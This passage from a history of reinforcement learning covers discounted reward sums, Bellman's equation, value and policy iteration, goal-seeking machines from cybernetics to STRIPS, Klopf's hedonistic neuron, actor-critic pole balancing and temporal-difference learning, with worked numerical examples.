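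### From one utility to a sum of rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided preferences between different periods by placing all the events they considered at a single moment. Their theorem still applies if each outcome is a complete history of what happens to the agent, from its first step to its last, but it then treats every history as a separate item. In the corridor, an agent that chooses twenty times between stepping and standing still has over a million possible sequences of choices, and the axioms alone allow the designer to rank them in any order. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the best action could then depend on the agent's entire past.

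One can always define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up correctly, but, as Bowling and colleagues note, the agent would generally need to remember the whole history to work out the next reward. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires further assumptions, which researchers began to state exactly for this setting in 2019.

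Economists had been using a sum over time since 1937, when Paul Samuelson published a short article on measuring utility. In the notation of Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a person at time t values a series of consumptions c at

u(cₜ) + D(1)u(cₜ₊₁) + D(2)u(cₜ₊₂) + …, with D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ.

Here u is the satisfaction from one period's consumption and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. If we call u(c) a reward and write γ for 1/(1 + ρ), this is the return. A discount factor γ of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11% per period.

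*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility, not to explain how people plan, and that he used choice over time to do it. In his procedure, an observer gives a person a sum of money that earns interest and records how she spreads her spending over the years. If she maximises a discounted sum of utilities, her spending reveals her utility function, up to its scale and zero point. The interest rate at which she would spend evenly reveals her discount rate, because interest and impatience cancel only at that rate. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum.

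Fievet also argues that utilities measured through time and utilities measured through gambles do not have the same status, since choices between gambles reflect an attitude to risk. Rewards serve as both kinds of utility. Without discounting, if a reward of 2 today and nothing tomorrow is as good as 1 on each day, then an even chance of 2 or nothing today must also be as good as 1 for certain. A person might reasonably accept the uneven days but refuse the gamble.

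### What adding up over time assumes

A sum does not allow one period to affect the value of another. Frederick and colleagues give the example that, if satisfactions add up, your choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether you had Italian last night or expect to have it tomorrow. Samuelson later pointed out that yesterday's wine affects how much you want wine today. The sum also excludes any preference for a pattern, such as preferring a steady life to one of highs and lows with the same discounted total.

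A designer can get around some of this by adding information to the state. If the state includes last night's dinner, the reward for Italian food can be lower when that dinner was also Italian. But each addition makes the planning problem larger.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) worked out which preferences over endless consumption programmes lead to a discounted sum. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later restated his two main axioms simply. First, trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens after tomorrow. Second, if two programmes begin with the same day, removing that day and moving everything else one day earlier does not change which programme is preferred. This is called stationarity. With some technical conditions, the axioms hold exactly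 when a person ranks programmes by a discounted sum with a single discount factor between 0 and 1.

Koopmans was interested in impatience, which he derived from the axioms instead of assuming it. The derivation is easy to follow when utility is a sum. If the best possible day is worth d more than the worst, an endless run of best days is worth d(1 + γ + γ² + …) more than an endless run of worst days. Koopmans assumed that a best and a worst programme exist, so this difference must be finite, which requires γ to be below 1.

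Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that Koopmans never specified in his original analysis which programmes the preferences covered, and that his axioms had the unintended consequence that u could not grow without limit. They repaired the theorem by restricting it to programmes with a finite discounted sum. Koopmans did not claim that his assumptions were realistic, and he acknowledged that there was no clear reason why goods could not complement each other across periods.

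Experimental evidence mostly contradicts the model as a description of how people behave. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 immediately. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who always discounted at 19% would have accepted $15.24 after a month. Other studies found that people may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because an extra day's delay always reduces the value of the larger sum by the same proportion.

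Daniel Read offered another explanation for results like Thaler's. He found similar discount rates for three successive eight-month periods, but a lower rate when he asked about the whole two years at once. People may therefore discount more per month over short intervals, whenever those intervals begin. This would still contradict Samuelson's formula, as would the finding that most people prefer a rising wage to a falling one for an otherwise identical job, although the falling wage pays more early on.

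Frederick and colleagues add that people who depart from the formula do not usually see their choices as mistakes. This matters if a reward is meant to represent what a person wants. An engineer writing a reward for a robot can choose a constant discount factor, and has a strong practical reason to do so.

### Bellman's equation

Richard Bellman, who worked on control theory and operations research, introduced the term "dynamic programming" in the early 1950s and published a book on the method in 1957. It solves problems in which the best decision now depends on decisions still to come. The equation at its centre describes the best return an agent can expect. If V(s) is that return from state s, then

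V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

The derivation starts by writing the return as R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …), where the expression in brackets is the return from the next state. If the agent takes action a and arrives in s′, the most it can expect from then on is V(s′), because in a Markov decision process how it got there doesn't affect what can happen next. The action is therefore worth R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), averaged over the states it might lead to, and the agent should take the action with the highest average. Whatever the first action was, the remaining actions must be the best ones from the state it led to. Bellman called this the principle of optimality.

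The derivation relies on assumptions that economists had been debating. Additivity lets us separate the first reward from the rest. Independence means that the best action in one possible next state does not depend on what would have happened in the others. With a constant discount factor, the agent has no reason to change its plan when it reaches the next state. If it discounted like the people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow, a plan that looked best today might not look best a month later.

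The equation has V on both sides, so it does not give V directly. Value iteration, the simplest way to solve it, starts with a guess for the value of every state, then puts the guesses into the right-hand side to get new ones. One pass over all the states is called a sweep. In the corridor with a reward of +1 for leaving, γ = 0.9 and a first guess of zero everywhere, the values change as follows.

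| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first sweep, only the third cell has an action that earns a reward. Stepping right from there is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, so its new value is 1. The second sweep gives the second cell a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third sweep gives the first cell a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A fourth sweep changes nothing, so these values satisfy the equation exactly. The best policy is to take the higher-valued action in each cell, which is always to step right.

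The values spread backwards from the exit, one cell per sweep, although the computation does not specifically start there. Hull's secondary reinforcement spreads in the same way as a rat runs a maze, but here the values are computed entirely from the table of rewards and probabilities, without any runs.

In problems with chance or loops, value iteration usually approaches the exact values without reaching them. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, because the update multiplies each old guess by γ before using it. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its original size takes at most 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and at most 459 with γ = 0.99.

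### Howard's policy iteration

Ronald Howard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a different method, policy iteration, in 1960. It improves a complete policy in rounds. Each round first computes the exact value of every state under the current policy. It then checks every state for an action that would be better if the agent followed the current policy afterwards. If there are any, it changes the policy to use them and starts another round.

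Suppose, as an example, that the can-collecting robot's actions have the following results. Waiting brings one can and leaves the charge as it was. Searching with a high charge always brings two cans, and half the time it leaves the charge low. Searching with a low charge brings two cans half the time and leaves the charge low. The other half of the time the battery runs flat, which gives a reward of −3, and the rescued robot starts again with a high charge. Recharging earns nothing and restores a high charge. If γ = 0.9 and the robot at first always waits, policy iteration goes through three rounds.

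| Round | When high | When low | Value when high | Value when low | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | Wait | 10 | 10 | Search when high |
| 2 | Search | Wait | 11.8 | 10 | Recharge when low |
| 3 | Search | Recharge | 13.8 | 12.4 | None |

In round 1, recharging would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than the 10 from waiting. Once the robot searches when its charge is high, a high charge is worth 11.8, so recharging is worth about 10.6 and is better than waiting. In round 3, no change improves the policy, so it is the best possible.

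The method can change several actions at once without making the policy worse. If following the new actions for one step and then returning to the old policy does not lower the value of any state, then neither does following them for two steps, or for any number of steps. Each round therefore either produces a better policy or stops. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so the method must eventually stop, and when it does, the values satisfy Bellman's equation.

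Value iteration needs almost seventy sweeps to get within 0.01 of the robot's exact values, although it settles on the right actions by the third. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds, but each one is more work because evaluating a policy exactly means solving a set of simultaneous equations with one unknown for each state.

### The benefits and costs of exact solution

Dynamic programming gave planners a recursive way to find the best policy without examining every possible future. For twenty decisions in the corridor, an exhaustive search would compare more than a million sequences. Twenty sweeps require only 120 evaluations of an action in a cell, and three sweeps are enough. If a gust of wind moves the agent back to the first cell, the policy already specifies the right action there.

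To use the method, the planner has to know every probability and every reward in advance. With a thousand states, the table of probabilities for a single action can have a million entries. In the late 1990s, when his student Robert Crites was working on a simulation of four elevators in a ten-storey building, Barto tried to write down the probabilities that a Markov decision process requires. He found the job formidable because they depended on passengers arriving, buttons being pressed and cars stopping, all of which affected one another. The program could simulate the building without containing those probabilities.

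The other drawback is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe them, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. A robot that has to visit every room in a building needs a state that records where it is and which other rooms it has visited. For 20 rooms there are about 10 million combinations, and for 40 rooms about 22 trillion. Enlarging the state to make rewards add up can therefore make the problem impossible to solve. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto and his colleagues estimated that a single sweep through them would take the fastest computers of the early 1990s more than a thousand years.

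Samuel's checkers program avoided both problems by looking only at positions near those that came up in play and estimating their values with a formula. It also backed up scores, moving the score of one position towards that of a later one, which is a form of the central operation in dynamic programming. Yet checkers was far from the problems that interested Bellman, and Barto found no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications, or to Samuel in Bellman's. He thinks the connection may have been too obscure at the time, but that early artificial intelligence more likely had too little contact with control engineering and operations research.

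Dynamic programming also seemed irrelevant to learning because it usually works backwards from the end of a task, while an agent's experience runs forwards. But a program can get the same result by going through a task forwards many times and updating its saved values at each step. Many AI researchers missed this and, well into the 1970s, dismissed dynamic programming as a recursive way of writing down breadth-first search, which examines all the possibilities at one depth before going deeper. Barto objects that this description leaves out the saved results, which a learning agent could use the next time it came to the same state.

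## Goals as target states, and the revival of learning from reward, 1943–1982

While economists and applied mathematicians developed the mathematics of reward, most designers of goal-directed machines represented goals as target states. Their machines acted to reduce the difference between the target and the current situation. This approach dominated the first decades of artificial intelligence. Learning from reward continued in only a few isolated systems until the late 1970s, when a project to test an unusual theory of the neuron revived it.

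### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the current state and a goal.

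Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to something else in space or time. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has such a final condition, but a clock does not, even though it runs in an orderly way.

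The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its distance from the goal controls its movement, and a deviation to one side produces a correction to the other. Suppose a device measures its error at each step and moves back by a fixed multiple of it. With a multiple of 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With a multiple of 2.5, the device overshoots by more each time, and the same error becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same failure in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

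This account made purpose acceptable again to scientists who had rejected it because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Signals from the ship's current position steer the torpedo. Unlike a reward, these signals give the direction and size of the correction needed.

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover when its feedback pushed the wrong way. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet, and the position of each magnet affected the currents that moved the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 randomly chosen settings. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations, and the switching stopped at the first one that kept all four magnets within their limits.

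Ashby meant the magnets to represent what he called essential variables, such as body temperature, which an animal must keep within limits to survive. Keeping them steady in this way is called homeostasis. The homeostat searched for a stable arrangement by trial and error, but it had no way to rate one stable arrangement as better than another.

### Simon's case for satisficing

In 1956 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that animals and people usually settle for something good enough, which he called "satisficing". Economists' models of choice assumed far more knowledge and calculation than psychologists' models of learning, and in the few situations where researchers had compared their predictions, the learning models seemed to fit behaviour better.

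Simon asked how simple a creature's method of choosing could be in reasonably favorable surroundings. He imagined a creature that wanders at random until it sees food, goes straight to it, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. If one place in ten thousand holds food, and each move brings a thousand new places into view, the chance of seeing no food in a hundred moves is about one in 22,000. A creature that can last that long between meals has little to gain from planning the best route.

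This creature does not need a utility function. If it needs water as well as food, it can look for whichever it will run out of first, without working out how much water a meal is worth. The argument assumes that the creature can satisfy each need separately and that its surroundings have enough food and water. It fails when time or supplies are so short that meeting one need means neglecting another.

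Finding the best point to stop searching requires an estimate of what further searching would turn up, and Simon argued that organisms often lack such estimates or can't do the calculation. His argument also counters a reply an economist could make, that stopping early is itself the best policy when searching uses time or resources.

### Reducing differences in GPS and STRIPS

The programs that Simon helped write also searched for a solution that met a description. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) presented the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they had developed with the programmer Cliff Shaw. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator (a possible action) that reduced that kind of difference. If the operator could not be applied yet, making it applicable became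 a subgoal, which GPS treated in the same way.

At the Stanford Research Institute, Nils Nilsson and Richard Fikes adapted the method for a robot that moved boxes between rooms. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, wrote each goal as a formula in logic. "Push a box to place b" becomes

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

which means that some object u is a box and is at b. Any box will do, and the robot may be anywhere. The description of each operator contains the conditions under which it applies, the facts it makes true and the facts it may make false. STRIPS assumes that all other facts stay as they were. An earlier system by Cordell Green had needed explicit rules, for example, to prove that a box stays where it is while the robot moves about.

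In Nilsson and Fikes's example, the robot is at a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS finds that C is still at c and that pushing C would change this. The robot has to be beside an object to push it, so being at c becomes a subgoal, and going there achieves it. STRIPS then has the robot push C away but leaves the destination open. The robot must be at b to move B to k, so STRIPS goes back and sets C's destination to b.

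| Action | Robot | B | C | Difference from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c | B is not at k, C is at c |
| Go to c | c | b | c | B is not at k, C is at c |
| Push C to b | b | b | b | B is not at k |
| Push B to k | k | k | b | None |

Going to c is the right first move, even though it leaves both differences in place. A robot rewarded only for removing differences would receive nothing for that move. STRIPS avoids this problem because it works backward from the goal to the conditions for reaching it. But someone has to describe the effects of every operator in advance, much as dynamic programming requires a table of probabilities.

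STRIPS stops when it can prove that the goal formula is true. Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, thought it very important to distinguish searches in which you can recognise what you are looking for from those in which you can't. An agent that receives a reward of 7 can't tell whether another action would have brought 8. It has to try the alternatives, and even then it may miss the best one. Simon's satisficing avoids this problem by setting in advance a level that counts as success.

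### Error correction mistaken for trial and error

As researchers turned to programs like these, they lost interest in learning. Barto recalls that they saw trial and error as a typical "weak method", a general technique that programmers use when they have no specific knowledge to apply. Early hopes that networks of simple units would organise themselves had also faded, especially after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of their limits in 1969. In 1974 Nilsson wrote that knowing how neurons work was irrelevant to the understanding of intelligence he and his colleagues wanted. Relays or vacuum tubes would do as well, he wrote, if they could carry out simple logical operations.

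Some researchers continued to work on networks, but the best-known ones did not learn from reward. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, learned to sort patterns into classes, and changed its weights when its answer differed from the correct one. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced ADALINE, which adjusted each weight by the rule

change in weight = α × (desired output − actual output) × input,

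where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the desired output is 1, the actual output is 0.4, the input is 1 and α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.06. The rule needs the desired output, which a reward does not supply.

Widrow and Hoff nevertheless compared their method to a boss who improves a worker by "trial and error experimentation with the structure of the worker". Barto quotes this as another example of researchers confusing correction with evaluation.

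The confusion arises easily when there are only two possible answers, because learning that one is wrong identifies the other as right. When there are ten, learning that one is wrong still leaves nine possibilities. Barto and Sutton pointed out that the perceptron's need for an environment that supplied the correct answers was separate from its better-known limitation, that it could separate classes only by a linear boundary. A perceptron that could draw any boundary would still need those answers.

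### The exceptions

In the Soviet Union, Michael Tsetlin studied simple devices, later called learning automata, that learned from a reward or penalty after each action. The responses were random, with probabilities that depended on the action and were not given to the automaton. One of his designs chooses between two actions and has a row of states for each. A reward moves it deeper into the row for its current action, and a penalty moves it back towards the other row, so it changes its action only after enough penalties.

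Suppose one action brings a penalty 20% of the time and the other 60%. With a single state for each action, the automaton switches after every penalty and in the long run chooses the better action 75% of the time. With three states for each, it does so about 97% of the time. The extra states keep it from abandoning a good action after a few unlucky penalties, but they also make it slower to leave a bad one. The automaton has no input that describes the situation, so it learns one action for all situations.

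Donald Michie, who had built the matchbox machine MENACE, and Roger Chambers connected actions to situations in BOXES, a 1968 program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into about two hundred "boxes". In each box, it kept a running estimate of how long the pole had stayed up after a push in each direction, and it generally chose the direction with the longer time. It learned only from failure, when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track, so nobody had to know the correct push at any moment. But the program learned nothing about a push until the trial ended, and a good push early in a short trial looked bad. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson returned to the same task in a 1983 paper.

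Widrow himself took up learning from reward in 1973. With Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra, he modified ADALINE to play blackjack, where the player repeatedly decides whether to take another card. After a win, the program treated each of its decisions in that hand as the desired output, and after a loss it treated the opposite decisions as desired. Some of these desired outputs were bound to be wrong, because a player can decide well and still lose, so the program relied on many hands to average out the errors. Widrow and his colleagues called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher. Barto describes the work as an isolated foray.

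At the University of Michigan, John Holland developed classifier systems, which learned from payoffs that the environment gave to the system as a whole. A classifier is a rule of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that", with a strength that reflects how useful the rule has been. Rules whose conditions fit the situation compete to act, and stronger rules have an advantage. In the best-known version, a rule that acts passes part of its strength to the rules that set up the situation for it, and the last rule in the chain receives the payoff. Over many repetitions, strength flows back to rules that act long before any payoff arrives, much as value spreads back through a maze in Hull's secondary reinforcement. The system also creates new rules by recombining parts of strong ones, so it can learn actions that its designer did not list for a given situation.

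### Klopf's hedonistic neurons

Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist, thought that learning machines had performed badly because their components had no goals. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, proposed that each neuron acts to maximize its excitation and minimize its inhibition. He expanded the theory in a 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*.

Klopf reached the idea through an analogy that he admitted was not rigorous. Brains and societies are both networks that adapt, spread their memories over many members and can recover after losing some members, so he suggested that a neuron might adapt in essentially the same way as a person. Aristotle held that people aim at happiness in everything they do, so neurons might also pursue pleasure. Klopf identified pleasure with depolarisation, the electrical change that makes a neuron more likely to fire, and pain with hyperpolarisation,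 which makes it less likely to.

The learning rule is a version of Thorndike's law of effect for a single cell. After a neuron fires, it waits for a few hundred milliseconds or more. If further excitation arrives within about a second, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time. The quantity it seeks to maximise over an interval is

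μ = D − H,

where D is the total depolarisation and H the total hyperpolarisation.

Klopf noticed that a neuron could raise this quantity in what he called a trivial way, by setting its inhibitory connections to zero and its excitatory ones to their upper limits. It would then be highly excited whatever happened outside it, and would learn nothing. His rule prevents this by changing only the connections that were active when the neuron fired, and only according to what followed. Sutton and Barto later placed the calculation of reward outside the agent for a similar reason.

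Klopf extended the claim to whole animals. Ashby had concluded that homeostasis was the goal of "a great deal, if not all" of a normal adult's behaviour. Klopf replied that animals seek a maximum, which he called heterostasis, and keep their temperature and blood sugar steady because they could not otherwise pursue it. Survival can be essential without being what an animal is trying to achieve. In Barto and Sutton's version, an animal seeks certain sensations, and evolution has selected the ones that usually lead to survival and reproduction. This is consistent with the behaviour of the hungry rats that ran for saccharin.

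He also claimed that families, cities and nations are maximisers because their members are, but this claim is much weaker. People who each pursue their own interest can leave everyone worse off, for example by overfishing a lake, and the same might be true of neurons. Barto and Sutton used game theory to study what would make such components cooperate. The idea about neurons has some support from a 2018 experiment, cited by Barto, in which Vivek Athalye and colleagues triggered dopamine release in mice whenever a group of neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity. The pattern became more frequent, although Barto notes that changes elsewhere in the brain could also explain this.

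### What a defender of homeostasis can reply

Keeping something steady can be described as maximising. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson made this point to Sutton with the example of a furnace, which would be maximising reward if the people in the room praised it for keeping them comfortable. If T is the room's temperature and the reward is −(T − 20)², the best policy is to hold the room at 20 degrees. Conversely, a defender of homeostasis can treat Klopf's maximiser as a regulator whose target is too high to reach.

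Sutton replied that a regulator drives an error to zero and is given the correct action, whereas a maximiser has to discover it. This difference in available information applies to an ordinary thermostat, whose design assumes that heating reduces cold, but less clearly to Ashby's homeostat, which had to search for settings that worked.

Another difference is when the system stops acting. The furnace's reward reaches its maximum, zero, when the room is at 20 degrees, and nothing can then increase it. In Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto recalls Minsky remarking that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing. Klopf could explain why a warm, well-fed animal still explores. Neurons stop responding to a repeated stimulus, so an animal that wants excitation must keep finding new stimuli.

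A defender of the regulatory view could answer that the animal also regulates its level of stimulation, and explores when that level is low. If so, it should avoid further stimulation once it has enough, whereas on Klopf's theory it should keep seeking more. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin still argues that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control what they perceive. Homeostatic reinforcement learning and active inference are later attempts to explain regulation and reward together.

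### The Massachusetts project

Klopf persuaded the Air Force to pay for a test of his ideas at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The project ran from September 1977 to August 1980 under Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, with Barto as a postdoctoral researcher. Sutton had come across Klopf's work in the library at Stanford and written to him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Massachusetts. Sutton joined as a graduate student about a year after the project began. Barto remembers that the senior researchers largely left him and Sutton alone to find out whether the idea was new and made sense.

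Barto and Sutton concluded that hardly anyone had tried building the law of effect into learning networks, despite a common belief that researchers had already done so and got little from it. Klopf's neuron was meant to connect its actions to situations without being given the correct answers. The perceptron connected outputs to situations but needed the correct answers, while Tsetlin's automata could do without them but did not connect their actions to situations. Barto and Sutton could find few earlier studies of systems that combined both abilities.

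They accepted only part of his theory. They thought that homeostasis and searching for a function's maximum were both too simple to explain even the simplest animal learning. They called their components "adaptive elements" because they thought it was too early to model real neurons in detail.

In simulations, small networks of these elements learned from a reward alone which action to associate with each situation. One network controlled movement through a simple landscape with landmarks. Another learned to predict the results of its actions and could then evaluate an action before taking it, which gave it a simple form of the latent learning Tolman had found in rats.

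## Temporal-difference learning, actor–critic methods and Q-learning, 1983–1992

The small networks that Barto and Sutton simulated around 1980 could learn which action suited each situation, but in many tasks the reward arrives long after the actions that led to it. Sutton handled this delay by having the agent learn to predict its future reward and use changes in the prediction as a substitute for reward that had not yet come. By the end of the decade, he, Barto and a British researcher, Christopher Watkins, had worked out that such an agent approximately solves Bellman's equation from experience, without a table of probabilities.

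### Balancing a pole with an actor and a critic

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983), Barto, Sutton and Anderson took up the pole-balancing task that Michie and Chambers had given their program BOXES. At each step, the controller receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, and it must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Anderson's code for a later version of the task, on a Colorado State University page, ends a trial when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart gets more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track. Each step in that code lasts a fiftieth of a second.

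In pole balancing, the reward is −1 when the trial ends in failure and 0 at every other step, so the designer never defines balancing. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992) described balancing as a by-product of avoiding the penalty. Discounting makes a late fall better than an early one. With γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth step from now gives a return of about −0.39, and a fall on the fiftieth gives about −0.006. Without discounting, every trial that ended in a fall would have a return of −1, and a controller that could not yet prevent falls would gain nothing by delaying them.

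The learning system has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the pushes. Like BOXES, it divides the possible situations into boxes and keeps a weight for each. To choose a push, it adds random noise to the current box's weight, then pushes right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. Without the critic, the actor changes its weights only after a failure, when it makes its recent pushes less likely, especially the latest ones.

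The critic learns to predict the return from each box. After every push it calculates the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the box the system has just left, s′ is the box it has entered, r is the reward for that step and V is the critic's prediction. The actor then adjusts its weights using δ instead of the reward.

Suppose the critic predicts −0.5 for a box in which the pole is leaning and −0.2 for one in which it is nearly upright. If a push moves the system from the leaning box to the upright one, δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − (−0.5) = 0.32, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the push even though the reward for that step was zero. A push that moves the system the other way gives δ = −0.25, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat it.

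If the pole falls from the leaning box, there is no next box to evaluate, so δ = −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. The critic eventually predicts −1 for any box from which the pole always falls at once. A fall from that box then produces no error, and the actor instead learns to avoid the earlier pushes that led into it. This partly solves Minsky's credit-assignment problem.

Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that BOXES could keep the pole up for 72,000 steps after 600 trials, while the actor and critic kept it up for more than 60,000 steps within 100 trials. These results come from different experiments, so they don't show how much of the improvement was due to the critic.

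Rosen and colleagues tested this more directly by simulating the actor with and without the critic, in ten runs of 100 trials each. By the end, the actor alone lasted 1,578 steps on average, or about half a minute at fifty steps a second. With the critic it lasted 131,297, or about 44 minutes. They had not tuned either system. The critic clearly helped, but it is unclear how reliably, because they stopped each trial at 500,000 steps and three very successful runs out of ten could account for the whole average with the critic.

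Rosen and colleagues got an even better result with their own rule, which gave the actor a bonus whenever it returned to a box it had visited earlier in the trial, with a larger bonus for a quicker return. The actor lasted over 400,000 steps on average. The rule relies on the designers' knowledge that returning to an earlier situation while balancing means nothing has gone wrong in between. In a maze, the same bonus would encourage the agent to go round in circles. Rosen and colleagues suggested that repetition should count against an action in some other tasks. The critic does not need such knowledge, because it learns which situations are promising from the penalty alone.

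The 1983 system depended on a well-chosen set of boxes. When Anderson later used a network that had to learn to divide up the situations itself, it needed about 10,000 trials on average to balance the pole for 7,000 steps. The 1983 system had also controlled only a simulated pole. Jervis and Fallside tried it on a real one, apparently for the first time, and found that its performance improved as it learned.

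### The temporal-difference rule

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton separated the critic's learning rule from the problem of choosing actions and treated it as a general method of prediction. His example is a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If she says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, she can raise her estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday. With a conventional method, she would have to wait until Saturday to see whether it rained before adjusting it.

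For an agent that collects rewards along the way, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces V(s). The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, δ. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor always steps right and earns +1 for exiting the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Every value starts at zero, and the agent updates each cell's value when it leaves that cell. An episode is one walk from the first cell to the exit.

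| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After episode 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Exact value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the error is zero until the agent leaves the third cell, when it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The agent adds half of this error to the third cell's value, which becomes 0.5. In the second episode, the error when the agent moves from the second cell to the third is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the second cell's value becomes 0.225. The first cell's value stays at zero until the third episode, when the second cell has a nonzero value.

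With α = 1, three episodes would produce the same numbers as the three sweeps of value iteration earlier in this history. Learning is slower here with a smaller step, but tasks that involve chance require one, because with α = 1 each new result would erase what the agent had learned from earlier ones.

The rule has the same form as Widrow and Hoff's for ADALINE, with r + γV(s′) in place of the desired output. The critic therefore learns by correction, but it computes its own target without a teacher. The actor still has to find good actions by trial and error.

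Samuel's checkers program had also compared successive scores, but without a reward. Barto remembers that he and Sutton did not fully appreciate the connection at first, and that he was surprised to find that Sutton, his student, had improved on a central part of such a famous program.

### Learning from a later prediction

Sutton used a board game to explain the advantage of correcting a prediction with a later prediction, which may also be wrong, instead of waiting for the actual result. In his example, a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90% of the time. In one game she reaches a position she has never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and then wins anyway. If she learns only from the result, she will conclude that the new position is excellent, because she won the only game in which it occurred. With the temporal-difference rule,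 she will conclude that it is poor, because it led to a position that usually loses.

She learns little about the new position from the lucky win that followed the bad one. Her estimate for the bad position already averages over many games, so it is a better basis for judging the new position than a single result. But this holds only if what happens after the bad position does not depend on how the player got there, as in a Markov decision process. Sutton noted that if the bad position always led to a win when reached from the new one, the temporal-difference method could do worse than learning from results, because the value of the bad position would combine two different situations.

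The simple rule has another weakness. In the corridor, it carries information about a reward back only one cell per episode. Sutton's remedy, the eligibility trace, follows from some arithmetic. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Wednesday, 75% on Thursday and 60% on Friday, and it does rain. Wednesday's error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Her estimate changes by +0.25 on Thursday, −0.15 on Friday and +0.40 when it rains, which also add up to 0.5. She can therefore correct Wednesday's estimate a little each day and make the same total correction as if she had waited until Saturday.

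To do this, the agent has to keep track of which earlier predictions each new error should correct. It keeps a trace for every state, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at each later step. The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. Each error then changes every state's value by

change in V(s) = α × δ × trace of s.

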